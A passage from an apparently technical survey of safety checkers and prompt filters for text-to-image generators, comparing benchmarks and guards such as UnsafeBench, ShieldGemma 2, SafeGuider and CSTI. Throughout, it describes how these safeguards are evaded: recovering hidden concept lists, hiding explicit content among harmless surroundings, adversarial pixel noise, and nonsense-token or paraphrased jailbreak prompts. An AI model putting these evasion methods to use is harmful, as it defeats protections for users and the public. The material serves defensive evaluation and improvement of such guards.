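The checker runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder to get an embedding. CLIP's training places pictures close to captions that describe them, so a picture of a storm should have an embedding near that of the word "storm". The checker compares the picture with 17 stored concepts and blacks it out if any of them matches too well:

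block if cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one i

Here x is the picture's embedding, cᵢ is a concept's embedding and tᵢ is that concept's threshold. Three more concepts represent depictions of children. If the picture is close to one of these, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes it stricter.

The developers published only the embeddings of the concepts, to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running long lists of candidates through CLIP and looking for matching embeddings. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, so the checker let violent pictures through. For pictures of children, the checker lowered the thresholds for these concepts, which made it stricter about sexual content but not about violence.

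This design resembles Latent Guard's, and a developer can update it the same way, by adding a concept or moving a threshold. But it lacks Latent Guard's trained layer, which picks out the relevant part of the input. CLIP summarises the whole picture in one embedding, so harmless details can outweigh an unsafe detail.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose the embedding mixes two directions at right angles, one for the forbidden concept and one for everything else in the picture. If the concept has a share w of the mixture, the similarity is

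cos = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

When the explicit concept's share of the picture is 80%, the similarity is 0.97. It falls to 0.71 at 50% and 0.24 at 20%. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the first two pictures and miss the third, although a person might find all three equally explicit. Rando and colleagues suggest splitting pictures into parts and checking each one, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight. Splitting would raise the concept's share in at least one part, but each additional check could produce a false alarm.

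The checker also had false alarms that were hard to predict from its list of forbidden concepts. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's, Penelope Cruz's, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts. Raising that concept's threshold would have stopped these false alarms but also let through more of the pictures the concept was meant to catch.

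### From photographs to generated pictures

Other early checkers learned from labelled examples, mostly photographs. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested whether such checkers also work on generated pictures.

Researchers used 158 keywords for unsafe content to search LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web, and Lexica, a large gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the results according to 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy, including violence, hate, self-harm and deception. After they removed pictures too unclear to judge, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

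The tests covered five dedicated checkers and three vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction and answer in text. The table shows F1 scores for sexual content, the category most of the checkers cover. The training sources come from the 2024 version of *UnsafeBench*.

| Checker | Labelled training pictures | F1 on web images (%) | F1 on generated pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
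| Stable Diffusion's checker | Not stated | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| NSFW Detector | Real-world | 78.3 | 67.8 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 65.0 | 59.6 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 69.2 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 67.4 | 86.6 |

The two dedicated checkers trained on real-world images did worse on generated pictures, and the one trained on generated pictures did better on them, as expected if checkers work best on pictures like those in their training data. But Q16, also trained on real-world images, had a slightly higher average on generated pictures across the categories it covers (62% compared with 58%). LLaVA, which had no special training on either source, scored 19 points higher on generated sexual images than on real ones. The two collections also contain different subjects, which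 may explain some of these differences better than how the pictures were made.

To find out why checkers misclassified some pictures, Qu and colleagues grouped those pictures by similarity. Many of the generated pictures that checkers missed were in an artistic style or were grids of small pictures. The researchers then took unsafe real-world images that the checkers had caught and made versions in each of these forms. NSFW Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger or the grid larger. This test is better evidence than the comparison of collections because the content stayed the same. However, it used only 17 original images, because the researchers discarded those whose content changed during editing.

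Sexual and shocking pictures were the easiest to detect, with average F1 scores near 80%, compared with below 60% for hate, harassment and self-harm. On hateful pictures, Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Both missed the same 58 hateful pictures, some of which showed neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols. Recognising a symbol takes specific knowledge, so labelled examples of that symbol would probably help more than adding more ordinary hateful pictures.

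A later test confirms that the oldest checkers classify generated pictures poorly. Leng and colleagues had two people label 400 of these pictures and compared the labels with the output of three checkers. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of the pictures, MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and the Moderation API, an online service, on 89.2%. The 59.0% result is weak because a checker that always gave the more common label would be right at least half of the time.

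### Training on both kinds of picture

Qu and colleagues then trained their own checker, PerspectiveVision, on four fifths of their collection. The best version is LLaVA with a small set of added parameters, and training changes only those parameters. Each training example contains a picture, definitions of some of the 11 categories, and the correct verdict.

The researchers varied the category definitions so that the model would have to use them, shuffling their order and leaving out up to ten categories that didn't apply to the picture. They also paired some unsafe pictures only with categories that those pictures didn't violate, and labelled these examples safe. For example, a violent picture is safe if the only rule concerns spam. Because the picture stays the same and only the rule changes, these examples play much the same role as matched safe prompts in a prompt filter's training data.

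The next table compares the F1 scores, in percent, of PerspectiveVision, GPT-4V, and the common combination of Q16 and NudeNet, which blocks a picture if either one flags it.

| Checker | UnsafeBench test pictures | MultiHeaded's training pictures | All generated pictures | All six collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision | 84.4 | 67.5 | 79.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4V | 71.7 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 83.0 |
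| Q16 and NudeNet | 58.5 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 80.3 |

Over all six collections, PerspectiveVision was barely ahead of GPT-4V. Its advantage was on generated pictures, which Qu and colleagues attribute to the generated pictures in its training data. But many of the test pictures came from the same gallery as those training pictures. MultiHeaded's pictures are a fairer test because they are also generated but come from elsewhere. PerspectiveVision still did better on them than the other two, but it scored 17 points lower than on its own test set.

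Qu and colleagues didn't compare PerspectiveVision with a version trained only on the web images, so part of the improvement could come from training on their 11 categories, regardless of the images' source. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so these scores also don't show which of the two improved.

Training made the checker much harder to fool with adversarial noise, which is pixel changes too small for a person to see. Under one of the stronger noise attacks, the dedicated checkers got almost every picture wrong, LLaVA got 59% to 71% right, and PerspectiveVision got 93% right on the UnsafeBench test pictures. This matters mainly for pictures that users upload, because someone who can only send prompts can't change the pixels before they reach the checker.

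### ShieldGemma 2 and training on borderline pictures

Newer checkers also build on vision-language models. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes one from Google with four billion parameters. The checker takes a picture and one written policy, such as a ban on gratuitous violence, and outputs whether the picture violates that policy.

The service doesn't have to accept a bare yes or no. It can compute a score from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

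score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of a word's probability. T controls how extreme the scores are, and α pulls them towards 0.5. With T = 1 and α = 0, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3 produces a score of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. With α = 0.1, the score is 0.7/1.1, or 0.64. The service can set a stricter score threshold for a children's app than for a medical archive without retraining the model.

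The team generated about 10,000 pictures for each of three policies, on sexual content, violence and dangerous activities. They systematically combined topics, places and visual styles. Including styles such as pixel art should help with the weakness that Qu and colleagues found. The team also added 120,000 web images with suspicious captions. Another Google model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the training data.

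The ShieldGemma 2 team also made adversarial pictures from image prompts that an earlier text classifier, ShieldGemma 1, judged differently from a much larger model. Some were unsafe prompts that the small classifier had passed, and others were harmless prompts that it had flagged. The team trained ShieldGemma 2 with and without these pictures and tested both versions on about 500 pictures per policy.

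The published results are percentages. The table converts them to approximate counts, using the share of unsafe pictures in each test.

| Policy | Unsafe pictures missed, without adversarial data | Missed, with it | Harmless pictures flagged, without adversarial data | Flagged, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 17 of 195 | 20 of 195 | 29 of 305 | 25 of 305 |
| Dangerous content | 30 of 335 | 27 of 335 | 27 of 165 | 14 of 165 |
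| Violence | 17 of 160 | 15 of 160 | 45 of 340 | 35 of 340 |

Training on the adversarial pictures barely changed total misses, which went from 64 to 62, but false alarms fell by about a quarter, from 101 to 74. The usual worry is that attack data will make a checker block too much. False alarms probably fell because the team collected false alarms as well as misses, so the new examples included harmless pictures that look suspicious, which a red team that reports only successful attacks would not supply.

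The effect was modest, and the conditions were favourable. The team chose the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2 and took the test pictures from the same kind of pipeline as its training data. The adversarial prompts had also fooled a text classifier, not the image checker. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a checker gains from training on pictures it has missed.

ShieldGemma 2's developers trained it for only three policies and didn't design it to judge the combined meaning of a picture and the text written on it. A service can write a new policy, such as one for the local harms that Rastogi and colleagues collected, but the model hasn't been trained specifically to apply it.

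### The same picture under different rules

Whether a picture counts as unsafe depends on the policy applied to it. The ShieldGemma team relabelled part of UnsafeBench according to Google's policies, and many pictures that Qu and colleagues had labelled unsafe became safe, particularly under the policies on violence and dangerous content. A checker trained on the old labels would have learned to block those pictures.

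*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this problem, with 28 policies that combine seven kinds of risk with settings such as social media, family services, journalism and medical education. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity in a teaching diagram, while a family policy forbids it everywhere. Each test case gives the checker one picture and seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and the picture is unsafe if any of the seven forbids it. The 2,000 cases reuse 265 pictures, nearly all of which are safe in some cases and unsafe in others.

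A checker that ignores the policies and blocks everything still gets an F1 score of 67% if half of the cases are unsafe. Song and colleagues therefore also measure a Policy Shift Score. They take pairs of cases with the same picture but different correct verdicts, and they count a pair only if the checker gets both right. Blocking everything scores zero, and guessing randomly would score about 25%.

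The table shows results in percent, separately for the policies of the kind used to train PolicyShiftGuard and for 12 held-out policies.

| Checker | Accuracy, familiar policies | Shift score, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies | Shift score, held-out policies | Time per picture (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 | 164 |
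| PolicyShiftGuard, 3 billion parameters | 86.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 50.5 | 129 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 | 5,964 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 48.4 | 1,038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1 | 25.7 | 53.5 | 11.8 | 1,066 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 51.4 | 4.8 | 50.2 | 4.3 | 134 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 2.0 | 50.7 | 1.1 | 278 |

ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard 4 do far worse than random guessing on the shift score because they usually give a picture the same verdict whatever the policy. Both accept policy text as input, but rewriting that text does not reliably change what they block.

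The larger PolicyShiftGuard has the best average F1 score, 76.9%, compared with 70.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, and it is about 36 times as fast. But its accuracy falls by 16 points on held-out policies, where Gemini is more accurate. A service that changes its rules often might therefore use a small checker like PolicyShiftGuard for established policies and a larger model for new ones until it has retrained the small one. People got 88% and 90% of the cases right in the two halves of the test.

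### Teaching a checker to change its verdict

PolicyShiftGuard's training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from 3,000 examples with the policies in random order and under changing labels, so that it can't rely on a policy's position or name. In the second, it trains on pairs that combine one picture with a policy that blocks it and another that allows it. The central part of the loss is

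L = max(0, m − [s(block) − s(allow)])

Here s(block) is the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy, s(allow) is its score under the permissive one, and m is the gap that training requires. Suppose m is 1 and the model gives a battlefield photograph a score of 2.0 under a family policy and 1.7 under a news policy. The gap is 0.3, so the loss is 0.7. Scoring all battlefield images as less safe would raise both scores equally and leave the loss unchanged. The model can reduce the loss only by widening the gap between its scores under the two policies.

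When Song and colleagues removed this term and trained on the second-stage examples in the ordinary way, the larger model's average F1 score fell to 59.2%, from 72.9% after the first stage alone. With the term, it rose to 76.9%. The additional examples therefore helped only when the training compared them in pairs. This is stronger evidence for matched examples than most of the experiments on prompt filters provide, because the two versions differ only in how the training used the pairs.

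The second stage raised the larger model's shift score from 57.5% to 70.4% on held-out policies but lowered it from 83.1% to 73.8% on familiar ones. A developer whose policies rarely change might prefer the model from the first stage.

Versions of the model trained to write out their reasoning before the verdict had lower F1 scores than the standard version at both stages and both sizes. The standard version answers in about five tokens, either "false", or "true" plus the category the picture violates.

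### Unsafe content in harmless surroundings

Vision-language models examine parts of a picture better than Stable Diffusion's original checker does, but they can still miss a figure in a crowded scene that they would flag in an empty one. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on about 36,000 generated unsafe pictures, varying the harmless surroundings. The checkers, which included GPT-4o and Gemini, each missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures.

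A language model trained on these failures made prompts up to six times as likely to evade detection, and its prompts also worked against commercial generators.

Miss rates of 4.1% to 36% aren't enough to rank the checkers, because all of the pictures were unsafe and a checker could miss few of them by flagging nearly everything. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and the general-purpose models that Song and colleagues tested may do better on such pictures.

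It still appears to be an open question how well retraining a checker on these failures would work, though they look like ideal material. A convincing test would leave whole types of surroundings, such as markets, beaches or concerts, out of the training data, then test the checker on them and measure false alarms on harmless pictures of the same places.

Retraining only on the missed pictures could teach the checker to treat crowds as a sign of unsafe content, so it might start blocking pictures of football stadiums. Attack prompts can similarly teach a prompt filter to block a writing style. Generating each scene again without the unsafe element would remove this shortcut, because crowds would then appear in both safe and unsafe examples. Image editing makes these pairs easier to produce than matched versions of nonsense-token prompts, but someone still has to confirm that each edited picture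 is harmless.

If the unsafe part of an image covers only a small area, annotators may miss it too, or disagree about whether it is prominent enough to count the attack as a success. A written rule on size and visibility would make their labels more consistent.

### Stopping a picture before it is finished

*Seeing It Before It Happens* describes a detector that works during generation. At each step, the diffusion model predicts how much of the current image is noise, and then removes some of it. That prediction depends on the noisy image and on the prompt's embedding:

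εₜ = ε(xₜ₊₁, t, c)

Here xₜ₊₁ is the current noisy image, t is the step and c is the embedding. A small five-layer classifier takes the predicted noise εₜ as input and determines whether to stop generation. It runs at step 5 of 50, so a blocked request uses only about a tenth of the usual steps.

The researchers trained the classifier on plain unsafe prompts and harmless captions, with no attack prompts. On six sets of sexual prompts, five of them produced by automated attacks, the classifier averaged 93.77% accuracy. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, it wrongly blocked 7.15% of the harmless ones. On plain unsafe prompts in seven categories, the false positive rate was 19.43%.

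The gap between 7.15% and 19.43% is not good evidence that the detector handles attacks better than plain requests, which would be surprising. The gap may arise partly because the attack prompts are all sexual, while the plain ones also cover subjects such as harassment and illegal activity. Small samples may also contribute. The detector had a false positive rate of 26% on one sample of ordinary sexual prompts and 6% on another, although both came from the same collection.

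These averages also use a separate threshold for each set of prompts. When the researchers pooled the prompts and used a single threshold, as a service would have to, the false positive rates were 7.44% for the attack data and 26.12% for the plain data. A service that received 100,000 prompts, 1,000 of them unsafe, would block about 7,400 harmless requests at the first rate and 25,900 at the second.

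The starting noise influences the predicted noise, so a detector of this kind could in principle distinguish a harmful picture from a harmless one made from the same prompt. This one didn't learn to do so because each label applied to a prompt rather than to an individual picture. The researchers used I2P prompts as the unsafe examples, although Zhang and colleagues found that most pictures made from I2P prompts are acceptable. To train a detector that judges individual pictures, a developer would have to finish each picture, label it, and attach that label to the noise predicted at step 5.

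On plain prompts, the detector's accuracy was 91.0% at step 5, fell to 80.8% at step 15 and recovered to 90.3% at step 50. If the detector relied on the emerging picture, its accuracy should improve as the picture becomes clearer. The early peak suggests that at step 5 it may rely partly on traces of the prompt, including the difference in style between I2P's prompts and short photo captions.

The comparison covered seven prompt filters but no checkers that examine finished pictures, so it doesn't show whether stopping early is less accurate than waiting until the picture is finished.

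### Who labels the pictures

Retraining a checker requires someone or something to label unsafe pictures. For UnsafeBench, two researchers judged each of 12,932 pictures, with a third opinion on disputed ones and a second round to assign categories. Qu and colleagues did this work themselves to avoid exposing outside workers to the material, and because a larger workforce would have needed training to recognise hate symbols. They limited their own exposure, scheduled breaks and held regular mental health check-ins.

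Automatic labels avoid most of this exposure, but they can differ widely between checkers. For one set of automated attacks in *From Seed to Harvest*, the measured success rate was 51% with NudeNet, 12% with Q16 and under 2% with Stable Diffusion's checker, partly because the checkers cover different kinds of harm. A new checker trained on labels from only one of them would miss the same kinds of images.

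Song and colleagues reduced the problem by asking models what a picture shows instead of whether it breaks a policy. Three vision-language models answered 53 questions about each of 8,973 pictures, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. A majority vote settled disagreements, and a program then applied each policy to the answers. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers, but most pictures presumably contain few of the 53 things, which makes "no" an easy answer to agree on. A more informative check, a human audit of the finished test set, found 95% of the cases acceptable.

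This method also makes policy changes easier. If a service decides to allow cannabis but not other drugs, a developer can edit one rule and recompute every label without anyone looking at the pictures again. A new rule about something the models weren't prompted to check for, such as vaping, would still require going through the collection again. The developer would then have to retrain the checker or, if it follows written policies well enough, change only the policy text it receives.

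### Pictures that developers may not keep

Some pictures can't go into an ordinary training set because they are illegal to view or own, such as sexual abuse material involving children. An ethics board approved UnsafeBench on the understanding that annotators would see no such material, and the collection contains none. A red team can't simply search for these failures and save the pictures for retraining, as it could with pictures of gore. The checker may therefore have the least direct training data for the content that a service most needs to block.

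The old Stable Diffusion checker shows one way around this. It combines separate signs of a child and of sexual content, both taken from word embeddings, so developers can build and adjust the rule without illegal pictures. A newer checker could instead combine two separately trained detectors, one for apparent age and one for sexual content, each trained on lawful pictures. But developers would struggle to measure how often the combination fails, because a direct test would require the same illegal pictures.

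Prompt filters and early stopping are more valuable for this kind of content than for others because they can prevent the picture from being made, whereas a checker at the end can only withhold a picture already on the service's computers.

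## The guards compared on attacks they were not trained on

Developers usually test a guard on prompts they chose themselves. Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreakDiffBench* that it is hard to tell how robust a guarded generator is without a standard test. Outside comparisons help, although several come from the makers of rival guards.

### Prompts that reliably produce risky pictures

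Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt because prompts in older collections often fail to produce the harm they are labelled with. They studied the usage policies of seven image services and technology companies and derived six main risk categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright and politics. These divide into 14 subcategories. Copyright, for example, covers logos and cartoon characters.

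The initial set had 12,251 prompts. Some came from older collections, and GPT-4o wrote others from pictures of protected characters or lists of objects linked to crimes. GPT-4o then rewrote every prompt to make its meaning clear, and a program removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o also assigned the categories, and people checked them.

In the next step, which sets the collection apart, the researchers ran each prompt through two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and dropped it if the pictures didn't show the intended content. For the remaining 6,432 prompts, annotators noted which visible elements made the pictures risky. By the researchers' own measure, 74% of the pictures generated from the collection are risky, compared with 32% to 55% for five older collections.

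To compare filters, they generated two pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model judged the pictures after being told which risky elements to look for. The table shows the percentage of prompts that still produced at least one risky picture, averaged over the finer categories.

| Guard | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal activities | Copyright | Politics |
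|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 76 | 82 | 66 | 78 | 90 |
| Word list | 2 | 17 | 26 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| NSFW text classifier | 4 | 19 | 33 | 16 | 61 | 24 |
| LAION's image checker | 14 | 74 | 81 | 63 | 78 | 90 |
| Q16 (image checker) | 84 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 76 | 68 |
| All four together | 0 | 15 | 22 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The two image checkers complement each other. LAION's checker stops pornography and almost nothing else, while Q16 misses most pornography but catches much of the violence. Neither was designed to recognise protected cartoon characters.

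The word list did best overall, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that risky prompts are easier to identify than risky pictures. But they wrote the list specifically for these categories, and GPT-4o had reworded the prompts to make their risk explicit. The published comparison also gives no false positive rates. A list that stops nearly all requests for logos and cartoon characters probably also blocks many legitimate prompts that mention the same names.

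The ranking of the filters changed when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts with five attack programs. MMA-Diffusion got many prompts past the word list because it replaces listed words with nonsense, but it was the least successful attack against the text classifier. Attacks in which a language model paraphrases the request, for example as a metaphor, did much better against the classifier. A test with only one of these attacks could therefore make either filter look better, depending on the attack used.

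### SafeGuider: removing words instead of refusing

Qi and colleagues built SafeGuider on their finding that the row for the end-of-prompt marker summarises the whole prompt. A small three-layer network turns that row into a safety score between 0 and 1, and prompts that score above 0.5 go straight to the generator.

Unlike Latent Guard and GuardT2I, SafeGuider learned from attack prompts. Its data consist of 9,275 harmless web captions from Conceptual Captions, 8,585 reworded unsafe prompts from ART's collection and 2,000 nonsense-token prompts from MMA-Diffusion. About 80% of each went into training, with the loss

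L = −(1/N_safe) Σ log pᵢ − (1/N_unsafe) Σ log(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is a prompt's safety score and N_safe and N_unsafe are the numbers of harmless and unsafe prompts. Because the formula averages each group separately, both groups carry equal weight even if one is larger. Within the unsafe group, MMA-Diffusion supplies a little under a fifth of the weight, so no single example dominates as it could in AEIOU's update.

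If a prompt scores 0.5 or lower, SafeGuider looks for a safer version of it. It removes each token in turn and measures how much the safety score rises, to find the tokens that contribute most to the problem. It then removes combinations of tokens, keeping the six most promising versions at each step. An acceptable version must have a safety score of at least 0.8, and its embedding must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The generator draws the picture from the accepted version's embedding.

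Suppose the altered beach prompt has a safety score of 0.10. Removing "beach" might raise the score only to 0.12, but removing the added adjective might raise it to 0.95 and leave a similarity of 0.80. The second version meets both conditions, so the user gets a picture of a clothed woman by the sea instead of a refusal.

This makes false alarms less harmful, because a harmless prompt loses a few words at worst. SafeGuider never refuses a prompt, so it could only produce a picture for 100% of harmless prompts, as Qi and colleagues report. The false positive rate of its first step is more informative. It was 0.70% on Conceptual Captions and 0.15% on MS COCO captions, which were not in the training data.

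Returning a picture instead of refusing is also less safe. On the sexual prompts from I2P, SafeGuider's first step alone would have let 5.48% through. With the second step, every prompt produced a picture, and NudeNet detected 83% less nudity than it did without a guard. The first percentage counts prompts and the second counts detections, and NudeNet makes mistakes. Still, a service whose priority is to prevent nudity would probably do better to refuse.

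In an adaptive test of SafeGuider, Qi and colleagues modified MMA-Diffusion to optimise for both an unsafe picture and a high safety score. At most 1.84% of the prompts got past the recogniser and produced nudity. When they optimised only for a high safety score, 7.34% got past, but only 13% of those still produced nudity. The attack started from P4D prompts, almost all of which SafeGuider catches, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 28% success rate against AEIOU.

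### Familiar and held-out attacks side by side

Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider on the fifth of its own data left out of training and on prompts from I2P, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, which it had not trained on either. They ran six existing guards on the same prompts, with each guard at its own threshold.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, tested an overlapping group of guards in a stricter way. They set every guard's threshold so that it blocked 5% of the same 300 harmless prompts, then compared how many unsafe prompts each one caught. Their own entry, called CSTI, works during generation. At each denoising step, the generator calculates its response both with and without the prompt, and CSTI uses the difference:

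D = H(prompt) − H(no prompt)

Here H is the activity in one middle layer of the generator. For each channel of that layer, CSTI records the average of D and its typical size at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A linear classifier turns these numbers into a risk score. For each kind of content, the classifier was trained on 144 plain examples of the forbidden concept, 256 harmless examples and no attack prompts.

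All figures are percentages for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Rows with different thresholds come from different studies and can't be ranked against each other. "None" means the guard trained on no attacks, and a dash means neither study gives a result.

| Guard | Attack prompts in training | Threshold | Familiar attacks caught | Held-out: P4D caught | Held-out: I2P, sexual, caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
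| SafeGuider | Yes | Guard's own | 98.0–98.9 | 99.5 | 94.5 | 0.15–0.70 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Not stated | Guard's own | – | 29.8 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | Not stated | Guard's own | – | 64.7 | 18.0 | 0.15–2.0 |
| AWS Comprehend | Not stated | Guard's own | – | 37.0 | 15.0 | 1.25–4.0 |
| NSFW text classifier | No | Guard's own | None | 85.3 | 75.0 | 29.4–35.1 |
| GuardT2I | No | Guard's own | None | 89.0 | 74.5 | 47.7–72.8 |
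| Stable Diffusion's image checker | No | Guard's own | None | 71.3 | 59.7 | 0.6–2.3 |
| NSFW text classifier | No | Set to 5% FPR | None | 12.2 | 10.9 | 5 |
| GuardT2I | No | Set to 5% FPR | None | 48.4 | 50.3 | 5 |
| Latent Guard | No | Set to 5% FPR | None | 55.8 | 20.2 | 5 |
| CSTI | No | Set to 5% FPR | None | 95.7 | 98.5 | 5 |
| AEIOU | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |

The NSFW text classifier's results depend heavily on its threshold. At its own threshold, it caught 85% of P4D's prompts, nearly as many as GuardT2I, but blocked about a third of harmless captions. When Li, Wu and colleagues limited its false alarms to 5%, it caught 12%. The two studies may have used slightly different selections from P4D, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. GuardT2I's 89% should be read with the same caution because it also came with many false alarms.

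The reported results understate the image checker's performance. Qi and colleagues counted every unsafe prompt that passed a guard as a miss, apparently even when the image was harmless and the checker was right to let it through.

SafeGuider is the only guard in its group with both a high catch rate and a low false positive rate, and the only one known to have been trained on attack prompts. The attack data may explain its results, but the comparison can't establish that, because Qi and colleagues didn't train a version of SafeGuider on plain unsafe prompts alone. CSTI also caught held-out attacks about as well without training on any attack data, though with a higher false positive rate.

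SafeGuider's results suggest that training on one nonsense-token attack helps a guard catch others. It missed 1.12% of prompts from MMA-Diffusion, which it had trained on, but only 0.46% of P4D's. Its published miss rate for Ring-A-Bell's sexual prompts is 0.01%, which must mean zero. Several other guards' rates fit a set of 243 prompts, and a single miss in a set that size would be about 0.4%. Among reworded prompts, SafeGuider's miss rate rose from about 2% for sexual prompts from ART's collection to 5.48% for those from I2P.

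Averages over topics can also hide a weakness. At the 5% setting, GuardT2I caught 85% of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts but only 25% of its violent ones, while Latent Guard caught a little over half of each. A service that mainly needs to block gore would therefore choose Latent Guard, and one that mainly needs to block nudity would choose GuardT2I, even though the two guards have almost the same overall average, about 40%.

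### When the test resembles the training data

*SPOT* compared guards on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using prompts from CoProV2 and I2P. The table shows the percentage of unsafe pictures it reported. A guard can do well on new prompts because they come from the same source as its training prompts. Latent Guard, for example, was trained on CoPro, the predecessor of CoProV2.

| Guard | CoProV2 | I2P |
|---|---|---|
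| None | 51 | 36 |
| Latent Guard | 6 | 16 |
| GuardT2I | 7 | 9 |

Latent Guard removed 88% of the unsafe pictures on CoProV2 and 56% on I2P. GuardT2I, which was trained on neither kind of prompt, removed 86% and 75%. I2P is harder for both, but Latent Guard's larger drop suggests that it did well on CoProV2 partly because it was trained on similar prompts.

These figures leave out harmless prompts, so they don't show that GuardT2I is the better guard. The same study ran each system on harmless captions from MS COCO and used FID to measure the distance between the resulting pictures and a reference set. GuardT2I raised the FID from 32.3 to 38.7, while Latent Guard raised it only to 33.6. A prompt filter doesn't alter the pictures it allows, so the FID rises because blocking some captions changes the mix of pictures.

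Harmless prompts can be too familiar as well. SafeGuider's false positive rate of 0.70% comes from the same collection as its harmless training captions.

The obvious prompts for testing a retrained guard are those left over from the attack that prompted the update. AEIOU's update was tested mainly this way. Removing near-duplicates doesn't make these prompts a reliable test of how the guard handles other attacks, because all prompts from one attack program may share a pattern that the guard can rely on, such as strings of broken words.

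A better procedure is to hold out whole attack methods. A developer with prompts from MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and DACA would train five versions of the guard, each without one of the methods, and test each version on the method it lacked. The five results should be reported separately, because an average can hide a failure on one method. All of the methods except DACA search for prompts that the encoder places near an unsafe request, so they are not fully independent. Holding out those four together would be a harder test of whether training on paraphrases helps against nonsense tokens.

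### When old attack prompts meet a new generator

An attack prompt is usually designed for a particular generator, and a different generator may produce a harmless image from it. Without a filter, the most explicit prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt produced risky pictures 98% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 21% of the time on PixArt, whose developers apparently suppressed pornography. If a test counts all those prompts as unsafe, a guard on PixArt gets credit for blocking many requests that would have done no harm.

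For prompts about logos, by contrast, the rate rose from 74% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 98% on Stable Diffusion 3, which is better at drawing lettering. Part of that increase comes from how Zhang and colleagues selected the prompts, because they kept only those that had worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. But the rate was still 97% on HiDream, which they didn't use in the selection.

An old attack can still work on a newer model. Ring-A-Bell dates from 2023, but Qi and colleagues found that 96% of its sexual prompts produced nudity on FLUX.1, which shares a text encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A developer has to generate new images to find out which prompts still work.

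Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, labelled each attack prompt by generating one picture from it with Stable Diffusion XL and having a vision-language model judge whether the picture was unsafe. Their detector, Wukong, examines the partly formed picture at step 10 of 50. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Guard | MMA-Diffusion | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell |
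|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 65.1 | 57.9 | 59.3 |
| NSFW text classifier | 59.6 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Latent Guard | 37.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| AEIOU | 42.5 | 40.2 | 40.8 |
| Wukong | 83.4 | 87.9 | 91.8 |

AEIOU flagged at least 99% of the prompts from these three attacks in its developers' tests, but here it did worse than guessing. The likely reason is that the labels changed. If the harmless examples are mostly attack prompts that failed to produce an unsafe picture, a guard that gives every attack prompt a high score can't separate the two groups, and its AUROC should be near 50%. Scores well below 50% need a further explanation, such as a difference in how Liu, Zhang and Long set up the guards.

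Either way of labelling can be right, because a service that wants to stop attackers may be happy to block failed attacks, while one that wants to avoid needless refusals may not. But a test that mixes failed and working attacks can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that only 300 of 1,000 old attack prompts still work on a new generator, and that the guard catches all 700 of the failed ones and 200 of the working ones. It catches 90% of the whole collection but only 67% of the prompts that still work.

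Generating one picture per prompt isn't enough to identify every prompt that can produce an unsafe one. Liu, Zhang and Long generated ten pictures from each I2P prompt. Only 32% of the pictures were unsafe, but 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture.

### When the harmless prompts are too easy

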